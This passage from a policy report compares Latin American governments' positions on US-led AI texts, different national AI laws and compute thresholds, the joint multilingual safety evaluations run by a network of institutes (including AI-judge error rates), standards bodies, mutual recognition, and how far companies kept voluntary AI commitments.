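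Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) reported that, back in Chile, Lincolao argued for a flexible law without risk categories and called the choice between innovation and safety "false". The finance ministry, the ministry that manages relations with Congress, and the president's advisers then objected to her draft, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). One objection concerned a proposal to let technology companies deduct the full cost of their equipment at once, which would reduce tax revenue.

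In November the Senate's science committee stopped waiting and voted unanimously to go ahead with the European-style bill. It set 4 December as the provisional deadline for amendments. The vote approved only the general idea of legislating, so senators can still rewrite every article.

Chile's government filed its substitute text for the AI bill on the day of the deadline. Under this text, companies could develop and use AI without prior authorisation, and penalties would come from general and sectoral laws, according to *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026). The government left tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works for later debate. Like the Carolina Principles, the text relies on existing law, although Chile is not a G20 member and did not have to endorse the principles.

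Legislators still support some regulation. In July, 128 deputies voted for the general terms of a separate bill on deepfakes, which would recognise a right to "digital integrity" and place duties on platforms and content creators, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026).

Chile's international record also changed with its government. Under Boric it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Under Kast it joined Pax Silica, and it is not on the published lists for either safety text that US allies signed in the autumn of 2026. But Lincolao still attended a UN meeting on AI governance in July, and Chile stayed in the Ibero-American AI Alliance.

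China buys more than a third of Chile's exports, mainly copper and other minerals, and the United States buys about a sixth. Chile's national AI centre leads the LATAM GPT project, so it has people who know how to build language models and could learn to test them. But supervision needs an authority as well as expertise. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024) reported that, under the 2024 version of Boric's bill, the future data protection agency was to impose penalties. The new government's text would leave more of this work to sectoral authorities.

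### Mexico

In the spring of 2026, Mexico presented its own ten Chapultepec Principles on the ethical development and use of AI instead of starting with a general law. The science ministry and the digital transformation agency wrote them. *Chapultepec 2026* (2026), an opinion article in favour of the principles, calls them the first part of a wider strategy.

The most debated Mexican principle is that nobody should automate a decision that cannot be explained. This is stricter than the OECD's revised text, which asks for explanations only where they are feasible and useful. An agency that followed the Mexican rule literally could not let a large language model decide who gets a welfare payment unless the agency could explain each decision. It could still use the model to summarise files for an official who made the decision. But the principles are an ethical charter, so a person who receives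 an unexplained decision would need a separate legal basis to challenge it.

*Chapultepec 2026* presents the principles as a possible Latin American "fourth path" alongside the American, European and Chinese models. It recommends that Mexico propose them to the OAS and UNESCO, and form a bloc with Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica. These recommendations are not evidence of government policy. A common position with Chile would be hard to reach because its government is moving towards the American model.

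Mexico belongs to the G20, so the US government counts it among the supporters of the Carolina Principles. Mexico is not a member of Pax Silica, though there is no public evidence that it refused an invitation.

Mexico sends more than 80% of its goods exports to the United States, by far the highest share among the region's large economies. The two countries' trade agreement with Canada already limits when Mexico can demand a company's source code, and the three governments scheduled a joint review of it for July 2026. Mexico therefore has strong reasons to avoid an AI law that American companies would call discriminatory, whether or not it signs another American text. China matters to Mexico mainly as a supplier of parts and consumer goods, and American officials have pressed Mexico to limit Chinese goods and investment.

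Mexico's digital transformation agency is a central body that could set AI rules for government departments. Outside government, supervision is weaker. In 2025 Mexico abolished its independent data protection institute and moved its work to a ministry, so the officials who would check the government's AI systems now report to the same president as the agencies that use them.

### Costa Rica, El Salvador and Peru

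At the end of 2025, Costa Rica had bills on AI but no general AI law. Its government joined Pax Silica, and its technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, called for independent tests of new systems before developers release them. The United States is Costa Rica's largest export market, and American manufacturers of chips and medical devices are major employers there. China is a less important partner, and in 2023 Costa Rica adopted 5G security rules that effectively excluded Huawei. The country has the policy expertise to argue for testing but no public institute that can test frontier models.

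In early 2025, El Salvador passed a law to promote AI that created a national AI agency attached to the presidency. American officials oppose new AI regulators, but this agency exists mainly to attract developers. President Nayib Bukele is also one of Trump's closest partners in the region, and his government joined Pax Silica and agreed a trade framework with Washington. The United States is El Salvador's largest export market and the source of most of its remittances. Chinese aid has paid for prominent public buildings, but China buys far less from El Salvador. The agency could supervise AI, though it may be reluctant to restrict the companies it recruits.

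Peru has gone further than its neighbours in making binding AI rules. Its Congress passed an AI law in 2023, and the government issued detailed regulations in September 2025 that ban some uses and put extra duties on high-risk ones. Peru is outside both the G20 and Pax Silica, and its government has made no prominent statement on the US-led principles. China is its largest trading partner, and a Chinese state company controls the new port at Chancay, north of Lima. The prime minister's digital office is in charge of applying the AI rules, but it would need specialists and money to check systems across the economy.

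### What explains the differences?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which summarised an industry alliance's study of ten Latin American countries, argues that no single set of rules suits every country. It advises each government to consider its politics, economic conditions and main industries. Variation in the region is therefore normal, but the advice does not show which of these factors decides whether a government supports an American text.

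The table compares the three possible causes with what each government has endorsed. It includes only Pax Silica and the Carolina Principles, because the full list of Latin American governments that endorsed the AI Opportunity Statement is less certain.

| Country | Relations with Washington | Largest goods export market | AI rules | US-led texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Close | Brazil | No general law | Pax Silica, Carolina Principles |
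| Brazil | Strained since the 2025 tariffs | China | Risk-based bill in the Chamber of Deputies | Carolina Principles |
| Chile | Closer since March 2026 | China | Two rival texts in the Senate | Pax Silica |
| Costa Rica | Close | United States | No general law at the end of 2025 | Pax Silica |
| El Salvador | Close | United States | Law promoting AI | Pax Silica |
| Mexico | Cooperative but often tense | United States | Ethical principles | Carolina Principles |
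| Peru | Less clear, with frequent changes of president | China | Binding risk-based rules | Neither |

The Carolina Principles give little help in choosing between the explanations. The US government says Argentina, Brazil and Mexico all endorsed them, despite their different politics, trade and laws. The text is probably flexible enough that governments had less to lose by agreeing than by refusing. Pax Silica is a better test because some governments joined and others didn't.

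#### Political affinity

Argentina, Costa Rica and El Salvador fit the view that governments close to Washington join its projects. Chile is the most useful case because much else stayed the same when its government changed. China was still Chile's largest customer and the European-style bill was still in Congress, but Chile joined Pax Silica within four months of Kast's inauguration. The comparison is limited because Pax Silica began only three months before Boric left office, and nobody knows whether his government would have accepted an invitation.

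Closeness to Trump doesn't fully explain the differences. Ecuador's President Daniel Noboa is close to him, and his government negotiated a trade framework with Washington, yet Ecuador isn't listed as a Pax Silica member. Washington may not have invited it, or may have wanted members with more to offer the AI supply chain. Brazil supported the Carolina Principles, an American text, while disagreeing with Trump about much else.

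Affinity also explains the positions of governments better than those of legislatures. Chilean senators from the left and the right voted to proceed with the European-style bill before Kast's ministers had filed their alternative. A president can sign on to a grouping alone but needs a majority in Congress to change the law.

Colombia may soon provide another test. Its new right-wing president, Abelardo de la Espriella, took office in August 2026, after the June summit, and Congress is considering an AI law, according to Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026). If political affinity is the main cause, Colombia should move closer to Pax Silica even though its trade has barely changed.

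#### Economic dependence

The World Bank (2026) found that the countries that joined Pax Silica before the first Latin American members tended to rely on the United States for defence and trade, while the United States relied less on them as export markets. It added that some may have joined for a share in AI investment and infrastructure. Costa Rica and El Salvador fit this pattern well.

Dependence on exports does not explain Mexico's absence from Pax Silica, since Mexico relies on the American market more than any other country in the table. One possible reason for its absence is that Washington already has binding trade rules with Mexico and gains less from its signature on a voluntary text. Chile is an exception in the other direction, since it joined even though China buys more than twice as much from it as the United States does.

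Argentina relies on Brazil and China for trade, but its need for dollars gave the US Treasury unusual influence. However, Milei chose to align with Washington well before the 2025 swap line, and he declined an invitation to join BRICS in December 2023. US financial help may therefore have been more a result of political affinity than a cause of it.

#### Existing domestic law

A government with strict AI rules might avoid texts that favour light regulation. Peru fits this explanation, and so does Brazil if bills count as well as laws. Argentina also fits, because it had no general AI law that would give it a reason to avoid such texts.

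Chile is the clearest exception among the seven. It joined Pax Silica while a European-style AI bill was before Congress, and its government later tried to change the bill. The EU is an even stronger counterexample from outside the region, since it has one of the world's strictest AI laws and still joined Pax Silica and endorsed the Carolina Principles. Mexico is also an exception, because it has no general AI law but did not join Pax Silica.

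Domestic law thus seems the weakest of the three explanations for who signs. It may matter more for how a government interprets a text after signing, because officials have to fit vague promises to the laws they already enforce. None of these tests is conclusive, because there are only seven cases and little information about whom Washington invited.

### The debate over signing

The main argument for joining Pax Silica is investment. Data centres need power, land and expensive equipment, and Latin American governments compete for companies that can pay for them. Brazil's Aguinaldo Ribeiro wants Congress to prioritise incentives for data centres, although he would keep them out of the AI bill, as Sobreira reported in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (2026). But Brazil can offer companies tax breaks without joining, so investment is a reason to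 join only if membership brings something that a government cannot arrange alone.

Access to chips and models could be that extra benefit, because American companies control much of the supply. But according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Pax Silica membership did not protect any country from the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models, because the company could not check users' nationality in real time and suspended the models for everyone. Membership could still help a country in ordinary times, for example when American officials decide which partners' chip orders to approve first.

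Supporters also hope for more influence. Lincolao told Chileans that a country that only observes is "a passenger". She was talking about building and testing AI, but the same reasoning applies to negotiations, since a government outside a grouping cannot help write its next text. Even members may not get that chance. Ten other governments signed the San Francisco Declaration without the six Latin American members.

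Minerals give Argentina and Chile some bargaining power, but perhaps less than their governments hope. The World Bank found that raw materials and data are rarely enough to offset developing countries' dependence on the main AI powers. A lithium producer has a stronger position if it can also refine the metal, make components or persuade a customer to build locally. It could ask for these things before signing, while the United States still wants its support.

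Opponents worry most that governments will lose the freedom to set their own policy. The Chapultepec article describes the ability to write rules as "a form of sovereignty". On this view, a government that promises a pro-growth regulatory environment before its Congress has finished an AI law takes a political risk more than a legal one, because companies can cite the promise against every strict clause.

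Rules written elsewhere can also fit local problems badly, and this applies to European models as much as American ones. In *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), three academics at Chile's Catholic University criticised the design of Boric's bill and argued that national rules need to work alongside those of other countries. Chile would gain little from copying Europe's categories if its authorities could not apply them, or from relying on existing regulators, as the United States does, if those regulators lacked staff.

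Ties with China are the third worry. Brazil, Chile and Peru sell more to China than to the United States, and the State Department's draft letter against "duplicative initiatives" suggested that some American officials wanted Pax Silica partners to choose between the two countries. Brookings noted that this wording could also cover independent projects unconnected to China. Chile would then have to consider whether American officials might object to LATAM GPT or the Ibero-American AI Alliance. No such objection is public, but a government could reduce the risk by stating when it signs that it will keep its other partnerships.

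## Why is it hard to turn shared principles into common standards?

Many of the texts described so far support testing advanced AI in some form, but none settles which models need a test, what the test should measure, who should run it or what should happen after a bad result. Governments have answered these questions separately in their own laws. A company that wants to use one set of tests in several countries has to reconcile those answers, and so does a regulator that wants to rely on another country's testing.

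### Different laws

The table compares the rules for developers of the most capable models in late 2026. It includes California because the United States has no federal AI safety law.

| Jurisdiction | Advanced models covered | Main duties on developers | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
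| US federal government | Models that the National Security Agency considers capable enough | None; developers may submit models for review | None under the order, though officials have used export controls |
| California | Models above 10^26 training operations | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, give whistleblowers a channel | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Japan | No separate category | A general duty to cooperate with government policy | None |
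| South Korea | Models at or above 10^26 training operations that meet further criteria | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the ministry | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for some breaches |

The EU's rules are the most detailed. A code of practice, drafted by outside experts and published by the European Commission in July 2025, explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers of these models should decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and should evaluate each model for four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They should also send a report to the Commission's AI Office before release. A company can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but must then show another way that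 it obeys the law.

Following the code gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that the EU has formally accepted as matching a law. A company that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with that law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the code offers no such presumption, and the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

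The standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those that decide who gets a loan, are late. In May 2023, the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on how companies that provide AI systems should manage quality.

EU legislators responded by postponing the rules, and the Council gave its final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Most rules for high-risk AI now apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices apply from August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only gained time. A Latin American government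 that wants to align with Europe's technical standards therefore has very little to copy yet, although it can read the law those standards are meant to support.

#### Washington and the states

In the United States, the federal government and the states disagree about who may regulate AI development. California's law requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* describes New York's RAISE Act as almost identical to California's law and reports that seven other states have similar bills.

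The Trump administration wants to replace these laws with a lighter national rule. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Many legal experts expected the order to face challenges, because only Congress can override state law in this way. Three months later, the White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) asked Congress to do so. It recommended that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" and that Congress rely on industry-led standards and existing agencies rather than create a new federal body to make AI rules.

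Members of Congress have proposed compromises that pair federal safety requirements with limits on state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and in return would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

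Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. The Lawfare article *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive, but says the election could bring a federal standard and closer ties to Europe. For now, a foreign government that wants to match American rules must choose between state laws that the federal government is trying to remove and a federal review process whose rules are secret. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described federal policy as "regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*).

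#### Japan and South Korea

Two of the closest U.S. allies in Asia have also passed AI laws, but the laws differ. Japan's law of May 2025 mainly promotes AI research and adoption. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved, but the law does not let them fine anyone.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is closer to the European model. It sets duties for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, energy and lending, requires labels on AI-generated content, and adds safety duties for the largest models. But the fines are tiny for a large technology company, and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

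#### Mapping tables

One remedy is a mapping table, or crosswalk, which lists the requirements of one framework beside the closest requirements of another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published crosswalks with Singapore and Japan that link its voluntary AI risk framework to their guidance. A company that has documented its risk assessment for one country can use a crosswalk to find where the same document fits in another country's framework.

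Crosswalks save paperwork, but they can make two rules seem more alike than they are. For example, the EU code and the California law would share a row in any crosswalk because both require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, yet their deadlines differ.

| Event | EU code of practice | California law |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days if it meets the state's definition of a critical safety incident |
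| Theft of model weights | 5 days | 15 days if it leads to death or injury |
| Death | 10 days | 15 days |
| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours |

A company could meet both sets of deadlines by always following the shorter deadline, but it would still have to file two reports with two authorities under two definitions of an incident. A crosswalk also has no legal force, so a regulator can reject a document that the crosswalk lists as equivalent.

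The German Marshall Fund suggests more modest cooperation. It advises European officials to avoid the term "AI safety", which has become politically contentious in the United States, and to work on narrower subjects such as catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and children's safety. It also recommends that they talk to the agencies that enforce state laws in California and New York. This might well improve information sharing, but state officials cannot make commitments for the United States, and Congress could still override the laws they enforce.

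### Different definitions

The EU, California and South Korea all use training compute to identify the models that need the most attention. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For most large language models, a good estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data.

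Training a model with 333 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^25 operations (6 × 333 billion × 15 trillion). This is a realistic size, since Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024.

In the EU, the model is at three times the threshold of 10^25 operations, so the law presumes that it poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and meet testing and reporting requirements. The developer can argue that the model isn't especially capable despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if other evidence suggests it is dangerous.

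The same model reaches only 30% of California's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the state's frontier law does not apply. California also counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and other major modifications, so the model would cross the threshold if its developer used a little over 7 × 10^25 more operations to improve it. Even then, the developer would have to publish a safety framework only if its annual revenue were above $500 million.

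South Korea's compute threshold is also 10^26 operations, and Japan has none. The US federal government does not use one for its voluntary review because the National Security Agency judges models by their capabilities. A developer can therefore face the strictest set of duties in Europe and none of the special frontier duties in California, South Korea or Japan for the same model.

As of late 2026, the leading models were almost certainly trained with far more than 10^26 operations, so they exceed every threshold in the table. The gap between thresholds mostly affects the next tier, which includes older, cheaper and freely downloadable models. These are the models a Latin American bank or ministry is most likely to run on its own computers.

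#### The same model in a bank

Argentina has no rules for frontier AI models and no general AI law. Suppose a bank there uses the model to answer customers and help decide who gets a loan. The bank still has to obey banking and data protection law, and its supervisor can ask how it controls its technology and suppliers. But no Argentine authority has to check whether the developer tested the model.

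If the developer also sells the model in the EU, it should have evaluated the model for the four dangers in the code or done something comparable. Its report goes to the AI Office, and the Argentine bank has no right to see it. The bank could ask for a copy in its contract, though a small customer may not get one. If the developer doesn't sell the model in the EU, it may never have written a report.

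Even a full report would leave out much of what the bank needs. Tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons don't show whether it rejects good borrowers from poor neighbourhoods or misunderstands Argentine Spanish. European law separately treats AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, whatever the size of the model. The EU postponed those rules, among others, to December 2027, but the duty to tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot still applied from August 2026 (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

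The bank might also fine-tune the model on its own loan records. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that threshold is 10^25, far more than any bank would use for fine-tuning. A bank in Europe could therefore change how the model treats borrowers without taking on the developer's duties. It would still have duties as a lender, which no AI law imposes on the Argentine bank.

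#### Would one threshold help?

If governments agreed on a single threshold for training compute, developers would at least know which models were covered everywhere, but training compute only roughly predicts how dangerous a model is. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute, and a model can also improve by doing more computation when it answers a question. A common threshold could soon be out of date, and an international agreement would be harder to amend than a national regulation.

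The alternative is to define frontier models by what they can do, as the National Security Agency does. This is closer to what governments care about. However, an authority must test a model to learn whether the rules on testing apply to it, and two authorities can reach different conclusions if they test in different ways. A shared definition based on capability therefore depends on shared test methods.

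### Different measurements

The network of evaluation institutes has published three joint tests, which give the best evidence so far of how comparable its members' methods are.

| Exercise | Leading institutes | What they tested | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Compare methods and two testing platforms |
| February 2025 | Singapore | Two open-weight models in ten languages | Check safeguards and the reliability of AI judges |
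| July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | AI agents, on fraud, data leaks and cybersecurity | Find problems in how institutes test agents |

The first exercise showed how much test results depend on settings that a published score usually leaves out. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported that members documented their approaches so they could discuss how differences in method affected the results. They ran the tests on both Moonshot, a toolkit from Singapore, and Inspect, which the British institute built, and this helped them look for ways to make the two toolkits work together.

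#### Ten languages, two models

The second exercise is the most informative about language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full set of 699 prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). Members translated more than 6,000 prompts or checked machine translations of them.

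Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. A third AI model then judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people at the participating institutes checked its judgements. Australia repeated the Mandarin test and Japan repeated the Japanese test on slightly different computing set-ups, to see whether the set-up affected the results.

The human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards in other languages were usually a little weaker than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model answered only about half of them acceptably. Both models, however, did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages.

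Part of the difference between languages came from the models' answers. When an English answer and its counterpart in another language received different ratings, the answers were materially different in more than 80% of cases. The rest of the difference came from the reviewers and the test.

The AI judge was another source of error. It disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15% and Mandarin at 10.6%. The rates for Farsi, French and Korean were between 6% and 9%.

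Most often, a model opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but explained the requirements for the sample. The judge passed the answer, but the human reviewer failed it.

If a regulator required 80% of a model's answers to be acceptable, a judge that got nearly one Japanese answer in five wrong could pass a model that should fail, or fail one that should pass. Human reviewers are more reliable but slow and expensive, and Vij and colleagues found that reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

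Law and culture also affected the ratings. Canada's reviewers translated the Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer made sense. The Cantonese test also had only 148 prompts instead of 699. Answers in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi often avoided a direct refusal, which speakers might find impolite, so a test that checks for an explicit "no" could miss some refusals.

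The study presents its results as indicative. It relied mostly on a single run for each language, had few reviewers, and put the jailbreak instructions in the user's message instead of the more usual system instructions.

The second exercise did not include Spanish or Portuguese. The organisers chose languages in which the institutes had fluent speakers, and the network still has only its ten founding members, none of them Latin American (AI Security Institute, 2026). Models may well be safer in Spanish than in Kiswahili, because developers have far more Spanish training data. But Japanese also has plenty of data, and the judge did worst in Japanese. A Latin American regulator can't assume that an English result holds in Spanish, let alone in Quechua or Guaraní.

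#### Who ran the tests

The third exercise tested agents, and the United States did not take part. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), Singapore led tests in nine languages on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the cybersecurity tests. The institutes cared more about problems in the method than about scores because agent testing was so new.

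*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each institute did in the three exercises. It distinguishes designing a test from controlling the computers and model access needed to run it. The leading institutes did both every time. Australia, France, Japan, South Korea and the EU's AI Office each ran some tests in at least one of the later exercises. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs.

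Kenya's role still grew. Its staff reviewed Kiswahili answers in the second exercise and designed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation in the third, but a leading institute ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools. AI judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues note that the people best placed to notice these errors had the least control over the tools, though they don't claim that the division of work caused the errors.

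Wealth alone doesn't explain who runs the tests, since Canada is rich and played much the same role as Kenya. The published records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. A Latin American institute thinking of joining should ask for direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of an exercise, which Adan and colleagues recommend for all participants. Otherwise it could spend years translating prompts and still be unable to run a test at home.

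#### Shared methods

The network's members have started to write down a common method. In December 2025 the American institute hosted talks on automated evaluation in San Diego, which produced a preliminary consensus, according to NIST (2026). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) followed in July, with practical steps for running an evaluation, tracking its results and finding errors in it. A new institute can use the document without joining the network.

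A common method makes results easier to compare but doesn't establish how bad a result must be before a government should stop a release. Members of the network may also want different things from the method. NIST said the American institute would keep advocating for "U.S. interests" in the network as well as for good measurement science. These goals usually don't conflict, but they could if a stricter test made American models look worse.

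Joint testing is also falling behind the written commitments. Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after the one of July 2025, although the Paris signatories have since promised a common framework for evaluation. The models in the second exercise were freely downloadable, so any institute with enough computing power could have run them. Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's permission. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, for example, Microsoft announced separate agreements with the American and British institutes to test its frontier models. A small country would find it harder to negotiate such an agreement.

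### Unequal capacity to write standards

Formal international standards on AI come from SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee that American officials promoted at their Latin American workshops. Its participating members are national standards bodies from more than thirty countries, including the United States, its main allies, and China. ANSI, the American body, runs the secretariat.

A draft standard normally passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If forty bodies voted, eleven could block a draft. Latin American countries are far from having that many votes. Brazil and the Dominican Republic have moved from observer status to participating membership, but they would need many partners from other regions to block a draft.

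Experts have more influence in the working groups that write the drafts, well before the formal vote. To take part properly, a standards body has to:

- name experts who can follow a draft for several years
- gather companies, officials and academics at home to agree on a national position
- comment on long technical texts, usually in English
- vote regularly and contribute to the committee's meetings

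A participating member of ISO that repeatedly fails to vote or contribute can lose that status and become an observer. ISO doesn't pay national experts, so their employers usually do, which favours large companies.

#### Adopting a finished standard

A country can also adopt a standard that others wrote. Chile's standards institute made ISO/IEC 42001 a national standard in 2024 (Díaz Parra, 2026, *Hoja de ruta para la gobernanza de la IA*). It requires organisations to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of their systems, check their own performance and correct problems. An outside auditor can then certify that an organisation meets the standard. The text is the same everywhere, so a certificate from an accredited auditor in Santiago should mean much the same to a customer in Madrid.

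An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, but does not show that any particular model is safe. The bank in the earlier example could follow every required procedure and still decide to accept a high risk, because the standard sets no limit on dangerous capabilities and prescribes no test for them. Certification also does not give a company the EU's presumption of compliance with its AI Act, for which the European standards bodies wrote a separate quality-management standard. ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore more useful to the bank than to the developer of its model, and even the bank would still need to test whether its lending was fair.

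Business groups in Chile, Colombia and Peru want to make adoption easier. A Colombian technology association worked with the US-based Center for International Private Enterprise to prepare Díaz Parra's plan, which proposes a regional platform for agreeing on technical standards and good practice, starting in those three countries. The first 12 to 18 months would be for building the organisation and developing tools, especially for small companies, which could then sell AI services across borders more easily.

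The platform could help small firms that cannot follow SC 42 on their own. But it would be a voluntary coordinating body, and business associations would hold all five seats on its board. Governments, universities and civil society could take part in discussions but would have no vote on its direction. Its standards would probably suit the companies that sell and use AI better than the people AI systems assess.

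### Mutual recognition

The most ambitious remedy is mutual recognition, in which governments accept each other's tests or certificates. Each government keeps its own law, and a company tests only once. Governments already do this for some goods, such as telecommunications equipment.

Experience with ordinary products suggests that common standards are hard to establish even between close partners. The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 covering six sectors. It worked for some, but the part on medical devices never came fully into operation, because each side needed to be confident that the other's assessors could apply its rules. Frontier models are harder still, since developers update them often and test results for one version may not hold for the next.

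At present, governments also have very few AI assessments from other countries that they could recognise. The EU's AI Act allows assessment bodies in other countries to certify high-risk systems if the EU has an agreement with their government. It provides no such certificate for general-purpose models, which developers evaluate themselves and report on to the AI Office. The American review is voluntary, and because its rules are secret, a European official could not check whether passing it satisfied any requirement of European law.

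Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) sets out the steps governments would need to take before they could recognise each other's assessments "where requirements and methods are equivalent". They would need to agree on compatible specifications for evaluations, the evidence an evaluator must provide and the qualifications evaluators need, and run more joint tests. Microsoft also wants governments to require official testing of the most advanced models before release, a much firmer rule than the US government has asked other countries to adopt.

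The steps are in a sensible order, because each is useful even if the next never happens. A shared list of qualifications, for example, would help a government hire an evaluator even if no other country recognised the evaluator's results. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the proposal, since it sells AI in many countries and would save money if it had to test only once. The proposal can still be sound, but regulators should check that a single test would be as thorough as the several it replaced.

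The condition of equivalence is the main weakness, because someone has to decide whether two methods are equivalent. The joint exercises suggest that the answer may depend on the language, the AI judge and the reviewers' legal assumptions. Governments that define equivalence strictly will recognise very few tests, but a loose definition could let a developer take its model to the most lenient evaluator and use the result everywhere.

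A Latin American government could start without a treaty by accepting foreign evaluations on its own terms. Chile could let a public hospital rely on the British institute's test for cyberattack and biological weapons risks, which are much the same in every country, and ask the supplier for extra tests of medical advice and privacy in Chilean Spanish. This would cost far less than a full national institute. But it would depend on the British institute publishing enough detail, and Chile would have no right to demand more.

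## Do voluntary principles change what governments and companies do?

Voluntary texts seem to have some effect on companies, mainly on what they publish. After the 2024 Seoul summit, for example, nine companies published their first safety frameworks. The evidence on governments is weaker, because the main studies count a wide range of ordinary activity as compliance. None of these studies can show what companies or governments would have done without the texts.

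### The White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them a year later. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models, share information about risks, protect model weights and label AI-generated content. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two researchers agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

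On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The weakest area was protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but the paper's individual scores imply 17%.) The average for labelling was 92%, but half the companies passed automatically because they made no audio or image models.

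A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. The companies had mostly not promised to publish proof, and a company might have good reason not to disclose how it guards its models. The scoring was generous in other respects. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

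The study measured how companies behaved after they signed and had no comparable score from before. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, while the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. Every company met the indicator on reporting what its models can do, something companies would want to advertise anyway.

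### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

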